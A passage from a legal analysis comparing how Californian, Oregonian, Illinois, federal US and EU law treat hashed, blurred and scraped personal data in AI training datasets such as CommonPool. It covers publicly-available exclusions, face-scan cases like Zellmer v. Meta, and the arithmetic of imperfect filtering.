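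### The Federal Trade Commission and hashed data

The state definitions closely resemble a test in the best practices that the FTC published in 2012. According to JD Supra's *At A Glance*, the FTC does not consider data reasonably linkable to a consumer if the company takes reasonable measures to de-identify them, publicly commits not to re-identify them, and prohibits recipients by contract from trying. The measures are sufficient if they give the company a "reasonable level of justified confidence" that nobody can reasonably link the data to a particular consumer, computer or other device. The test therefore allows some remaining risk, as the GDPR does.

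The agency's later statements sound stricter. In July 2024 it published the post *No, hashing still doesn't make your data anonymous*. Klie (2024), in *Hashing Doesn't Make Data Anonymous, FTC Rules*, quotes the agency as saying that "data is only anonymous when it can never be associated back to a person". Taken literally, this would rule out even an insignificant risk. But a blog post does not change the law, and this one was mainly a warning to companies that describe hashed data as anonymous. DLA Piper's *FTC reiterates that hashed and pseudonymized data is still identifiable data* (2024) reports that the agency has long held this view.

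Hashing turns a name, an email address or a file into a string of characters. The same input always produces the same string, so anyone who knows a name can hash it and look for the result. Telephone numbers are even easier, because a computer can try them all. There are at most 10 billion ten-digit numbers, and a machine that computes a billion hashes a second would need:

10,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 10 seconds

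Replacing every telephone number in a set of captions with its hash would hide very little. CommonPool's file hashes have a similar weakness, since anyone with an exact copy of an original photograph can compute its hash and find the matching row.

JD Supra's *Hashing doesn't mean de-identifying* notes that the FTC is particularly concerned about recipients of hashed data who can undo the hashing, as in its case against BetterHelp, an online counselling service. It also reports that FTC staff intend to act against deceptive privacy claims. A company that advertises a scraped dataset as anonymised could therefore face a federal complaint about that claim, even if no state privacy law covers it.

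### The health privacy rule

Unlike the other tests, the privacy rule under the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) provides a checklist. An organisation can de-identify patient data by removing 18 kinds of identifiers of patients and their relatives, employers and household members. These include names, telephone numbers, email addresses, web addresses, dates more precise than a year, full-face photographs and comparable images, and any other unique identifying characteristic. Most places smaller than a state must also be removed, although the first three digits of a ZIP code can stay if enough people live in the area. The organisation must also have no actual knowledge that somebody could identify a patient from the remaining data.

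The alternative requires an expert with suitable statistical knowledge to find, and document, that the risk is very small that an anticipated recipient could identify a patient from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information.

The checklist is closest to what people usually imagine by an anonymised dataset, but it doesn't cover most scraped data. HIPAA applies to health plans, most health care providers, organisations that process their claims data, and their contractors. A company that scrapes a leaked medical photograph is normally none of these, although the hospital that leaked it may be.

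Oregon accepts data de-identified under the HIPAA rule only if the data derive from patient information held by an organisation subject to HIPAA or the federal rules on human research. A scraper can't claim that its data are de-identified in Oregon just because it removed the 18 identifiers listed in the HIPAA rule.

### A blurred picture, a face and a resume

Suppose a dataset contains three items about Odalys Brennick, an invented piano tuner. The first is a photograph of her at work in an ordinary room, with her face blurred and no caption or web address. The second is a clear portrait, also without a caption or web address. The third is her resume, with her name and contact details removed but her current employer, her city and the year she finished her training still included.

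The table assumes that no public exclusion applies. For HIPAA, it assumes that a hospital holds the items as part of a patient's file.

| Test | Blurred photograph | Clear portrait | Resume without a name |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Probably unlinkable, but de-identified only if the holder also meets the three conditions | Not de-identified, since a face search could link it to her | Not de-identified, since her career could lead to a public profile |
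| Oregon | Probably de-identified, with separate duties for the holder | Not de-identified | Not de-identified, but the law may not apply to all uses |
| FTC | Probably passes if the holder makes the promise and binds recipients | Fails | Fails |
| HIPAA checklist | Passes if nothing else on the list remains, such as a distinctive tattoo | Fails, because full-face photographs are on the list | Fails until the employer's name and the city are gone |
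| HIPAA expert | Could pass | Very unlikely to pass | Depends on how rare the remaining details are |

A typical CommonPool row would have a weaker claim to being de-identified than Brennick's blurred photograph because it includes a web address. Web addresses are on HIPAA's list of identifiers, and under the other tests the address makes the row easy to link to a person.

The checklist can also leave in too much information. After removing Brennick's employer and city, the hospital could keep her job titles and year of training, which are similar to the details that still fitted 20 hydrologists in the earlier example of Edda Marholt. An unusual career could still identify her, and the hospital would then have to rely on the rule about unique characteristics or on what it actually knew.

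Oregon's law protects people only when they act outside "a commercial or employment context", and it exempts information processed solely to enable a job application. A recruitment agency could rely on that exemption, but a developer training an image model could not, because the training has nothing to do with finding Brennick a job. The developer might instead argue that Brennick wrote her resume in an employment context. That argument is harder to dismiss, but it would not cover the children and other relatives whose details appear in some scraped resumes. California's definition of personal information has no similar gap, because it expressly lists professional and employment-related information.

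### Promises and contracts for a free download

A compiler can't make a public dataset de-identified just by publicly promising not to re-identify anyone and attaching terms that forbid users to do so. These conditions apply in addition to the factual test, which a row containing a name fails. They matter only for data that are already hard to link to anyone.

Even for such data, California's contract condition is difficult to meet with a free download. Every recipient must accept all the duties in the definition, including making its own public commitment and binding anyone it passes the data to. CommonPool's curators released their table under a standard Creative Commons licence, CC BY 4.0, which contains no promise about re-identification. The licence also forbids users to impose extra restrictions on people who receive the material from them, so a user who passed on California's conditions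 could breach it.

A compiler could write different terms and require users to accept them before downloading, as LAION does for Re-LAION-5B. If the compiler included the promises that California requires and checked who was signing, it might satisfy the wording of the contract condition. Oregon would also expect it to monitor compliance and respond to breaches, which is feasible with 50 known laboratories but hardly with many anonymous users. If somebody posts an unauthorised copy, the people who download it will not have agreed to any terms.

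American law gives contracts more weight than the EDPB does. In the EU, a contract can at most support technical measures, whereas in California, data shared with others can't count as de-identified without one. A company that shares data with a few partners may therefore find the American tests easier to plan for, but this is little help to someone compiling a public dataset.

### Publicly available information

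The second way out does not depend on cleaning the data at all. The CCPA excludes publicly available information from its definition of personal information, and recognises three kinds:

1. Information that is lawfully available from government records.
2. Information that a business has "a reasonable basis to believe" the consumer lawfully made available to the general public, or that lawfully comes from widely distributed media.
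3. Information that the consumer disclosed to somebody who then made it available, if the consumer had not restricted it to a specific audience.

The CCPA also excludes lawfully obtained, truthful information about matters of public concern. A press photograph of a governor at a rally might be excluded on several of these grounds.

Oregon's exclusion covers government records, widely distributed media, and data that a controller "reasonably has understood" to have been lawfully made public by a consumer. It has no equivalent of California's third category. Neither statute defines widely distributed media, so it is unclear whether the phrase covers a blog with few readers.

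The current text of the California exclusion does not say that public data lose the exclusion if a business uses them for a different purpose, although Hong and colleagues suggest that they may. The 2018 act contained such a condition, but the legislature deleted it in 2019, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 435 (Wahab)* (2026). At that point the exclusion covered only government records. Voters added the other two categories in 2020.

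Hong and colleagues also suggest that a business might still face restrictions on using a publicly posted health detail. But under the current text, sensitive information that is publicly available counts as neither sensitive nor personal information.

#### The argument that open web pages qualify

A developer can reasonably argue that a page anyone can open is public. Common Crawl's software follows robots.txt files and doesn't log in to websites, so any visitor could copy the same pages. People who want a smaller audience can use a password or the privacy settings on a social media site.

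The statute also requires only a reasonable belief. In arguments reproduced in the committee's analysis, a coalition of business associations points out that businesses cannot always find out how information became public, especially years later, and argues that the law should not punish them for facts they could not have known. The coalition also invokes the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects freedom of speech and, with it, the public's right to receive information that has lawfully become public.

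California's third category may be the most useful to a scraper because it does not require a reasonable belief. The coalition gives the example of someone who provides details to a professional association for its public directory. On a broad reading, the category could also cover a resume that an applicant emailed to a recruiter without restrictions, if the recruiter then posted it online. Consumer Reports' *SB 435 (Wahab) Defending Californians’ Privacy Act* (2026) calls the exclusion ambiguous. The group warns, in a passage the committee quotes, that the third category could "swallow the whole of CCPA", because people rarely tell every company they deal with to keep their information private.

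#### The reply about indiscriminate scraping

Hong and colleagues argue that a scraper who copies billions of items without looking at them cannot form a reasonable belief about any of them. The software records that a page opened, but not who posted the material, whether they were allowed to, or whom they expected to read it. In their view, the law requires assessing context, which indiscriminate scraping makes impossible. They read "widely distributed media" narrowly, as covering journalism and deliberately public communications such as letters to the editor.

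The audit gives an example of what a scraper may not know. The auditors found a login screen on specsserver.com, a website that supplied about 0.4% of CommonPool's rows, or roughly 50 million. The site may have added the screen after the curators downloaded the images, but nobody can tell from the dataset whether it did.

The wording supports Hong and colleagues on one important point, because the second category requires a belief that "the consumer" made the information public, unless it comes from widely distributed media. The person in a photograph is often not the person who posted it, so being able to open a page isn't evidence that the subject made the picture public.

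Hong and colleagues conclude that CommonPool as a whole falls outside the exclusion, which goes further than the text requires. The statute applies to information rather than to whole datasets, and a developer could reasonably believe that a government report or a newspaper's photograph is lawfully public. Hong and colleagues accept elsewhere that some of CommonPool probably qualifies. A developer who selected sources, recorded why each one seemed public and removed doubtful ones would have a much better case than one who took everything.

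It is much harder to reasonably believe that the people concerned made everything in CommonPool public. The curators' warnings and the audit, which found passports and credit cards, each give readers specific reasons for doubt.

The reply does not rule out California's third category, which requires no belief. But the consumer must have disclosed the information to the person who made it available. A thief who publishes stolen files does not meet this condition, and neither does a doctor's office that publishes a photograph the patient agreed to let only the doctor use. It is unclear whether a woman "discloses" her face to a stranger who photographs her in the street. No court or regulator in California or Oregon appears to have decided how these categories apply to a scraped training dataset.

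#### Faces collected without people's knowledge

California law never treats biometric information as publicly available if a business collected it without the consumer's knowledge. Scraping is nearly always done without the person's knowledge. Clearview's face vectors would be an obvious example of biometric information collected this way.

It is less clear whether an ordinary portrait is biometric information. The CCPA defines the term as physical or behavioural characteristics that someone uses, or intends to use, to establish identity, which suggests that a portrait in a training set for an image generator doesn't qualify. But the next sentence of the definition includes images of the face from which software can extract a faceprint. Read alone, that sentence would cover almost every clear portrait, and the exclusion for publicly available information would then be of little use for scraped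 faces. The narrower reading is probably better because the first sentence seems to control the second, but a developer who later used the pictures for face recognition could not rely on that reading.

Oregon's statute is clearer on this point. Its definition of biometric data excludes photographs, and also data taken from them unless someone generated or used the data to identify a specific person. A portrait can still be ordinary personal data. Hong and colleagues argue that Oregon requires consent for using any child's details, even from a public website, because all personal data about children under 13 are sensitive. However, sensitive data are a subset of personal data, and the statute excludes public information from personal data. The consent rule therefore applies only to details that are not lawfully public, and a child's details often aren't when somebody else has posted them.

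### The attempt to narrow California's exclusion

In June 2026, California state senator Aisha Wahab rewrote an earlier bill, SB 435, so that it would delete the "reasonable basis to believe" wording and the entire third category. Mahoney (2026), in *Legislative Update and Authorization of Agency Positions on Pending Legislation*, recommended that the state's privacy agency support the bill, partly because of mass scraping. She argued that the current wording lets businesses avoid their obligations "simply by asserting a belief".

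That probably overstates the problem, since a belief without a reasonable basis is not enough. The business coalition defended the wording because it sets an objective standard. But the same standard also allows the argument about indiscriminate scraping. If a developer has to show facts that support its belief, the fact that the page was online may not be enough.

The coalition objected that the bill would make businesses liable for honest mistakes, for example if a government office had accidentally released a record. The committee's analysis was more sympathetic to the bill and doubted that the First Amendment would prevent it. Another Assembly committee held the bill back on 13 August 2026, so the wording about reasonable belief and the third category remained in the law.

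Another bill, SB 923, may matter more to people who want their data deleted. According to the committee's summary, the CCPA gives consumers a right to delete information that a business has collected from them. This right may not cover scraped data, even if the data are personal information, because a scraper collects them from somebody else's website. MLex's *Calif. lawmakers pass bill expanding CCPA deletion rights* (2026) reported on 2 September that lawmakers had passed SB 923, which would extend the right to data from brokers and other third parties. The bill would then have needed the governor's approval.

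California's privacy agency has also acted against data brokers, companies that sell information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Mahoney mentions a recent case against a broker that sold lists of people with Alzheimer's disease. The Delete Act lets Californians send one deletion request to all registered brokers. But it uses the CCPA's definition of personal information, so brokers can keep scraped details under the same exclusion for publicly available information.

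Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Oregon Consumer Privacy Act* (2026) reports that Oregon now bans the sale of precise location data. The ban could affect a company that sells scraped photographs with coordinates in their metadata, unless the law excludes the coordinates as publicly available.

### Illinois and measurements of faces

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) covers much less information than the other state laws, but individuals can sue under it, and it has no exclusion for public information. Before collecting somebody's biometric identifier, a private company must explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and obtain written authorisation. Biometric identifiers include a "scan of hand or face geometry" but not photographs. A company therefore doesn't need authorisation under BIPA to copy a portrait from the web, but it may need authorisation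 to measure the face in it.

#### IBM's Diversity in Faces

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a dataset built from about a million photographs on Flickr. IBM wanted to help researchers make face recognition fairer, and it added measurements of the faces, such as distances between features. Two Illinois residents, Steven Vance and Tim Janecyk, sued IBM and several companies that had obtained the dataset, including Microsoft and Amazon.

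IBM argued that the Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) excludes data derived from photographs. In 2020 a federal court in Chicago disagreed and let most of the case against IBM continue. On that view, publishing a photograph on Flickr doesn't permit a company to measure the faces in it.

Microsoft and Amazon won their cases in 2022 on a different ground. A federal court in Seattle found that they had not used the dataset mainly in Illinois, and BIPA does not apply to conduct elsewhere. The court did not decide that the measurements were anonymous. The territorial limit is a serious obstacle to using BIPA against scrapers, because developers can download and process a dataset anywhere.

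#### Zellmer v. Meta

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature then looked for people it could name. Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, the opinion of a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, describes how it worked:

1. Software detected each face and cropped the picture around it.
2. It centred and scaled the face.
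3. It converted the face into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature.
4. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's Facebook friends who had turned on face recognition, and then deleted the signature.

The lower court had ruled against Zellmer because Facebook could not realistically get consent from every stranger in its users' photographs. The Ninth Circuit rejected that reasoning because BIPA protects any "person", including people who have no relationship with the company. A developer holding millions of strangers' faces therefore can't defend itself by arguing that it would be impractical to ask for their consent.

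Zellmer still lost, because the court held that a scan of face geometry is a biometric identifier only if it can identify someone, and Meta had produced evidence that its face signatures could not. Nobody could work backwards from a signature to a person, and each signature existed for only a fraction of a second. Zellmer replied that a signature could predict age and gender and included the position of the face in the photograph, but the court found that none of this would identify him.

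The court considered whether Meta could identify non-users, regardless of whether it wanted to. It approved an earlier ruling, in a case against Apple, that face scans may be covered even if the company doesn't use them to identify people. This is close to the approach of the CJEU, which also looks at what a holder could do.

The ruling is less helpful to a developer who stores face vectors. A face search can compare one vector with another, so it doesn't need to reconstruct a face from a vector. Facebook could not identify Zellmer from his signature because it had no template of him and deleted the signature at once. A company that keeps vectors of scraped faces beside captions containing names can make the comparison that Facebook could not. The opinion distinguishes an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit treated Facebook's stored templates as the kind of harm that BIPA was meant to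 prevent.

The decision also depended on the evidence the two sides presented. Perkins Coie calls it influential. But Goldman (2024), in *Facebook Defeats BIPA Face-Scanning Lawsuit*, notes that courts do not ordinarily look to the Ninth Circuit, which sits in the western United States, for the leading interpretation of an Illinois statute. Other courts could reach a different conclusion.

Under this reading, CommonPool's released table probably contains no biometric identifiers. Its face coordinates, like those in Zellmer's case, show where a face is in the picture but don't identify the person. BIPA would not cover Brennick's portrait, because it is a photograph, or the text of her resume. It might cover a vector that a developer computed from the portrait and kept.

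### The EU and US tests compared

A clear portrait taken from the open web is normally personal data in the EU, but in California and Oregon it may fall outside the main privacy statute because it is public. Illinois regulates it only when someone measures the face. The lack of an attached name does not by itself make the portrait anonymous in any of these places.

| Law or test | Question asked | Whose ability to identify counts | Effect of publication | Who is covered |
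|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR (EU) | Can someone identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used? | The holder's and that of others with realistic access to the data and the means | No general exclusion | Organisations in the EU, and others that offer goods or services to people there or monitor them |
| CCPA (California) | Can someone reasonably link the information to a consumer, and has the holder met the three conditions? | Not specified | Excluded if it fits one of the three public categories, except biometric information collected without the person's knowledge | For-profit businesses in California above a threshold |
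| Oregon | Can someone reasonably link the data to a person or a person's device? | Not specified | Excluded if lawfully public under the statute | People and organisations, including many non-profits, above a threshold |
| FTC's 2012 test | Is the company justifiably confident that nobody can reasonably link the data, and has it made the promise and the contracts? | Not specified, but judged by the company's justified confidence | No exclusion in the test itself | Mainly commercial companies |
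| HIPAA | Has the organisation removed the listed identifiers, or has an expert found a very small risk? | For the checklist, what the organisation actually knows; for the expert, an anticipated recipient's | No general exclusion | Health plans, most health care providers, claims processors and their contractors |
| BIPA (Illinois) | Can the scan of a face identify a person? | In *Zellmer*, mainly the company's | No exclusion | Private companies whose relevant conduct is mainly in Illinois |

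## Why partial cleaning does not make the whole collection anonymous

A scraped dataset may contain both a blurred photo of a woman whom probably nobody can identify and a resume with a name and telephone number. But compilers and developers rarely make legal claims about single rows. They publish, sell and train on the collection as a whole, and would like to apply one legal label to all of it.

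### The rule for mixed datasets

Some anonymisation techniques protect only some of the people in a dataset. Paragraph 36 of the EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation therefore distinguishes between an anonymous record and an anonymous dataset. A dataset counts as anonymous only if the likelihood of identification is insignificant for every person in it. Some people may be easier to identify than others, as long as the likelihood is insignificant for all of them.

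If anyone remains identifiable, the dataset is mixed, and its holder must treat all of it as containing personal data subject to the GDPR unless they handle the parts separately. Suppose a company has 1,000 mountain photographs, ten of which show recognisable hikers and the rest only rock and ice. Training a model on all 1,000 would involve processing personal data, but if the company moves the ten into their own folder, it can use the other 990 without considering the GDPR.

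Under paragraph 87 of the draft, which refers back to this rule, an identification technique can succeed even if it works on only one person. A compiler therefore can't dismiss a single named caption as negligible.

A dataset can also be mixed because the cleaning protected only one group of people. For example, Talus pointed out in her letter that the measures for sharing Alphabet's search data anonymise only the person who typed a query. The GDPR still fully protects the people the queries and results are about, so a rival search engine that receives the data has its own obligations towards them. Similarly, blurring faces does not protect a photographer whose name is in the image's metadata.

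### The precedent behind the rule

The EDPB supports its rule by comparing it with *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (CJEU, 4 July 2023). Germany's competition authority had objected to Meta collecting data about users' visits to other websites and apps and linking that data to their Facebook accounts. Some visits can reveal sensitive information, such as a person's health or political opinions, and Article 9 of the GDPR generally prohibits processing such information.

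In paragraph 89 of the judgment, the court considered data that a company collects all at once, without being able to separate the sensitive items from the rest at the time of collection. It held that the prohibition covers the entire set if it contains even one sensitive item and no exception applies.

This is only an analogy, because all the data in that case were already personal. The court was deciding which rules applied to personal data, whereas paragraph 36 concerns whether data protection law applies at all. But the reasoning carries over fairly well: a company should not escape an obligation by mixing the data that trigger it with data that don't.

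The EDPB's draft is stricter than the judgment in that it considers whether the holder actually handles the parts of a dataset separately, while the court considered whether they could be separated. A company that could sort its data but hasn't done so gets no benefit from being able to. The draft is milder in its consequences, because it only brings the whole dataset under the GDPR, where its use may well be lawful, while the court's rule can make processing the whole dataset unlawful.

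One resume that mentions a disability makes a scraped dataset mixed, and it may also extend the Article 9 prohibition to the entire download.

### How many people a filter leaves behind

Let *N* be the number of people in a dataset before cleaning and *m* the miss rate, here the share of people whom the cleaning fails to protect. On average, *mN* people remain. If the misses are independent of one another, the chance that nobody remains is:

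(1 − m)^N ≈ e^(−mN)

The approximation is very close when *m* is small. For a 99% chance of no leftovers, *mN* must be at most about 0.01, because e^(−0.01) ≈ 0.99. With a billion people, *m* must therefore be at most about one in 100 billion.

| Miss rate | People expected to remain out of 1 billion | Chance that nobody remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 100 million | Practically zero |
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Practically zero |
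| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 99% |

In the curators' test, CommonPool's face detector missed at least one face in about 9.5% of the images with visible faces. At that rate, a set of seven such images is slightly more likely than not to include at least one with a missed face (1 − 0.905⁷ ≈ 0.503).

In practice, misses cluster. Detectors tend to fail on the same kinds of faces, such as small ones in dark pictures, and a filter that misses a resume will probably miss its copies too. Clustering doesn't change the expected number of leftovers, but it makes a result of zero more likely. Suppose the billion people fell into 10 million groups of 100, and the filter either caught or missed each group as a whole. The miss rate would then have to be below one in a billion. That limit is a hundred times looser than if misses were independent,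 but no filter tested on CommonPool or on resumes comes close to it.

The calculation is also too simple in treating everyone the filter catches as safe. Let *q* be the share of missed people who are identifiable, and *r* the share of caught people who are still identifiable from a caption, a link or their clothes. The share who remain identifiable is then:

mq + (1 − m)r

Suppose a face detector misses 10% of the people in a dataset, and half of those are identifiable. Of the people it catches, 20% are still identifiable from captions and links. In total, 23% of people remain identifiable (0.05 + 0.18). A perfect detector would lower this only to 20%, so the compiler would do better to work on the captions and links.

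#### Proving that nobody is left

A compiler who inspects a random sample of *n* people from the cleaned dataset and finds nobody identifiable can rule out, with 95% confidence, only miss rates above roughly 3/*n*. After a clean sample of 100,000 people, there could still be 30,000 identifiable people in a billion. Demonstrating a miss rate as low as one in 100 billion this way would take a sample of 300 billion people, 300 times as many as the dataset contains.

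The compiler would therefore have to check everybody, because finding one identifiable person is enough to show that the dataset contains personal data. At one image per second, checking 12.8 billion images would take about 3.6 million hours, or some 2,000 years of full-time work.

### Why size alone does not settle the question

The legal standard applies to each person separately, so a very large dataset about people is not necessarily personal data, even if cleaning always misses something. Suppose each of a billion people in a dataset has a one-in-a-billion chance of being identified, and nobody stands out. On average, we would expect one identification, but the likelihood is insignificant for every individual, which is all that paragraph 36 requires.

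Cleaning a scraped dataset leaves almost no risk of identification for some people and near certainty for others. A woman whose name is still in a caption is identifiable to anyone who reads it, even if, before the filter ran, each person had only a one-in-a-million chance of being missed. The compiler therefore can't rely on an average risk across the dataset to treat her data as anonymous.

A named caption can be found even among 12.8 billion, because captions are text and can be searched. A former partner who knows the woman's name can search for it, and a data broker can run software that picks out anything resembling a name. The compiler's better argument is that perhaps the chance of anybody ever reading the caption is insignificant, which would be persuasive if people could only browse the dataset at random. Hong and colleagues found resumes and passports with keyword searches and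 a freely available filter. They also observe that the presence of sensitive content can be enough to trigger privacy law, whatever the scale.

One known identifiable person left in the collection is therefore enough to stop it from counting as anonymous. The number of such people still affects the harm and what the compiler can do about it. A compiler that learns of ten identifiable people can delete their rows in an afternoon, but with 100 million it can only run another filter, which will also miss some people. Authorities also consider the number of people affected when setting a fine under the GDPR.

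Under the EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping, a large number of people in a dataset can even help relieve a controller of the duty to inform each of them, if doing so would take disproportionate effort. The assessment covers the dataset as a whole and also considers how old the data are and what safeguards the controller has adopted. In one of the draft's examples, a developer collects posts by thousands or millions of people, going back 20 years and without direct identifiers, and only has to publish a notice. In another, a developer collects recent discussions among 5,000 people, with their full names and email addresses, and has to inform each of them.

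### When nobody can find the personal part

The draft on web scraping says only that the "GDPR applies to the processing of personal data" in mixed datasets. Read literally, this is narrower than paragraph 36 of the anonymisation draft, because it leaves the pictures of rock and ice outside the GDPR even if they are in the same folder as the pictures of hikers.

The difference largely disappears when the holder can't tell which records are personal. Copying, publishing or training on the whole collection then means doing the same with the personal data in it. The table compares the mountain photographs in both situations.

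| Obligation | The ten hikers are in a separate folder | Nobody knows which pictures show hikers |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful basis | Needed only for using that folder | Needed before using the collection as a whole |
| Security | Required for that folder | Required for everything |
| Request for deletion | The company searches ten pictures | The company may have to search 1,000 |
| Data leak | A concern only if that folder leaks | A concern if any part that might show a hiker leaks |

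Even in the last column, a picture of a glacier does not become personal data. Nobody can use the GDPR to demand a copy of a picture that relates to no one, and paragraph 36 is consistent with this because it treats the dataset as *containing* personal data. On this reading the two drafts are compatible, because the scraping draft describes which data the law protects and the anonymisation draft describes what follows for a holder who can't isolate that data.

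The EDPB accepts that scrapers, and anyone who obtains a dataset from them, may struggle to determine what personal data the dataset contains and whom it is about. The EDPB says it is "not obvious" how they can meet the GDPR's principle of accountability, which requires controllers to be able to demonstrate compliance, but insists that they must still meet it.

Under Article 11 of the GDPR, a controller whose purpose does not require identifying people doesn't have to collect extra information just to comply with the law. It may not have to answer a request for access or deletion until the person supplies details that make identification possible. For instance, a hiker could send the company the web address of her picture.

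### What incomplete cleaning achieves

Suppose two companies scrape the same websites to train image generators. One filters out documents, children's sites and telephone numbers, and the other keeps everything. Both hold personal data, but the first is in a much better legal position.

#### Minimisation and legitimate interest

The GDPR's principle of data minimisation limits controllers to the personal data they need. According to the scraping draft, this does not prohibit training on very large volumes of data, but controllers must leave out personal data that serve no purpose. For example, training an image generator does not require credit card details. The EDPB recommends setting precise criteria before scraping and excluding sites used mainly by minors.

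Cleaning also supports a claim of legitimate interest. Collecting data more narrowly helps to show that the processing is necessary. Promptly deleting or anonymising unnecessary data reduces the impact on people, which helps the company when its interests are weighed against theirs. The EDPB's draft on anonymisation makes the same point about controllers who immediately anonymise data and delete the originals.

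Two examples in the scraping draft show how much safeguards can matter. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, without additional measures to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A company training a text generator can generally rely on legitimate interest if it uses only content that people clearly made public themselves, respects copyright, limits what the model memorises, names its sources and makes it easy for people to exercise their rights.

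Mitigating measures are supposed to go beyond what the GDPR already requires, so deleting data that a company should never have collected may count little in its favour. CommonPool's blurring would probably count for less than blurring by a company that destroys its originals, because users can switch the blurring off and the link table still leads to the unblurred pictures.

#### Leftover sensitive data

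Partial cleaning may be most valuable for data covered by Article 9, since paragraph 89 of the *Meta* judgment would otherwise put nearly every large scrape at legal risk. The EDPB looks for a way to avoid this result in *GC and Others*, a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines. The court held that the Article 9 prohibition applies to a search engine, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator had to check a search result when the person concerned asked, rather than check every page in advance.

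The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to sensitive data that a developer collects by accident, if four conditions hold:

1. The processing is relevantly similar to a search engine's.
2. The sensitive data are incidental leftovers that the developer did not mean to collect.
3. It is difficult or impossible to tell whether, and to what extent, the collection includes sensitive data.
4. The developer does what it can to prevent the sensitive data from spreading.

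The fourth condition requires the developer to filter before collection and delete sensitive data as soon as they are discovered. The developer must also test the model for leaks and monitor its output. A developer who did no cleaning could not use this argument. The argument is also poorly suited to someone who publishes a scraped dataset, because publication spreads whatever the filters missed.

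The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had already applied similar reasoning in May 2025, when it refused to stop Meta from training AI models on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. Meta had removed some identifying details, such as addresses and licence plates, but nobody in the case disputed that the remaining data were personal. Mondaq's *AI models may be trained with publicly available data from social networks* lists this partial removal among the factors that helped Meta establish a legitimate interest.

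The judges accepted that the training data would include sensitive information and cited the rule about a single sensitive item. But according to heise online's *Cologne ruling*, they held that, for information about third parties, the prohibition needed "activation" by a removal request from the person concerned. They also considered it impractical to anonymise datasets of this size.

The ruling is a limited precedent for scrapers. The court issued it in urgent proceedings after only a summary examination, and left open whether to refer the Article 9 question to the CJEU in a full case. The judges also said that scraping the web would intrude further on people's rights, because Meta's safeguards would not work there. Meta's users could object in advance through a form, but most people in a scraped dataset have never heard of whoever compiled it. In *AI hot mess*, law professor Pesch sees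 shortcomings in two German rulings on Meta's training.

#### What cleaning cannot repair

Cleaning personal data needs a lawful basis, just as scraping does. The EDPB presumes that anonymisation has the same basis as the processing before it, if both belong to the same activity and serve the same purposes. This helps only companies that had a lawful basis for scraping.

Removing most of the personal data may not reduce every risk in proportion, either. Hong and colleagues cite research suggesting that when developers remove some personal details from training data, a model may memorise others that remain. A company that has deleted 99% of the telephone numbers may therefore not have made its model 99% less likely to output one.

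### The objection that data protection becomes a law of everything

The legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova warned in her 2018 article *The Law of Everything* that the GDPR's definition of personal data was becoming too broad to work. As sensors and data analysis spread, almost any information, even weather measurements, might come to relate to somebody. The GDPR's demanding obligations would then apply to everything, and nobody could meet them.

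The rule for mixed datasets makes this worry more pressing. If a library scans 10 million old books and one contains a handwritten dedication to a living person, then on the strict reading the whole archive contains personal data until someone finds that page. Nearly every large corpus would be in the same position, whatever its compiler did. Authorities could not supervise them all, so enforcement would be arbitrary, and careful organisations might give up projects that careless ones continue.

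Part of this objection is hard to answer. The GDPR's drafters were probably thinking of organisations that know whose data they hold, and the EDPB's admission about accountability suggests that nobody has fully worked out how the Regulation's duties apply to a collection too large to read.

But a numerical threshold would be worse. Suppose the law called a dataset anonymous whenever fewer than one person in 1,000 remained identifiable. In a dataset of a billion people, nearly a million could lose every right under the GDPR, including the right to have a scan of their passport deleted, because the compiler had protected everyone else. The library's dedication seems trivial mainly because it would do little harm, and the GDPR allows that to be considered when weighing interests or setting a fine.

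Applying the GDPR to a dataset also does not mean banning it. Purtova suggested eventually abandoning the boundary between personal and other data and adjusting protection to the situation. She did not recommend protecting fewer people. Her criticism therefore supports more flexible duties better than it supports calling more datasets "anonymous". The part of the Digital Omnibus that would make legitimate interest easier to establish for AI would add this kind of flexibility, whatever its other faults.

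Others want the rules to be tougher. The American privacy group EPIC has urged the EDPB to go further in its guidelines on scraping.

#### The burden on research

A doctoral student who downloads a mixed dataset to study image recognition becomes responsible for the personal data in it, with no legal department to help. Even the researchers who audited CommonPool had to hold the documents they were warning about. If the rules deter academics but not large companies, the public may learn less about what these datasets contain.

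The GDPR's allowances for research apply to personal data, so researchers can benefit from them without claiming that their data is anonymous. The EDPB names scientific research and statistics as typical cases in which informing everybody individually may be impossible or disproportionate, and it warns controllers with other purposes not to rely routinely on this exception to the duty to inform. A laboratory still needs a lawful basis and adequate security, which don't seem excessive requirements for a collection that may contain strangers' passports. Hong and colleagues kept their images on a secure server and altered personal details in the examples they published.

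#### The incentive to clean

A company may see little reason to pay for filters if removing 99% of the personal data leads to the same legal label as removing none. It has even less reason to measure what the filters missed, because documenting the remaining personal data produces evidence against its own claim of anonymity. CommonPool's curators published their face detector's error rates, which let outsiders estimate how many faces it missed. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs might encourage developers to disclose less.

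Cleaning does have legal benefits, as the two companies scraping the same websites showed, but they are harder to predict than the effect of a label. No authority has said how much a given miss rate strengthens a claim of legitimate interest, so the incentive to clean is weaker than it could be. The problem with measurement is simpler to solve, because a compiler has a reason to hide its miss rate only if it has called the dataset anonymous. If it instead describes the dataset as "filtered, with an estimated 9% of faces missed", it loses nothing when somebody finds a face.

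### Possible ways out

#### Separating the personal part

Paragraph 36 points to separation, since a holder who handles the parts separately can treat the anonymous part as anonymous. But a compiler has to find the personal records first, and any that the search misses end up in the supposedly anonymous part. A face detector misses the same people whether the compiler uses it to blur faces or to move images to another folder.

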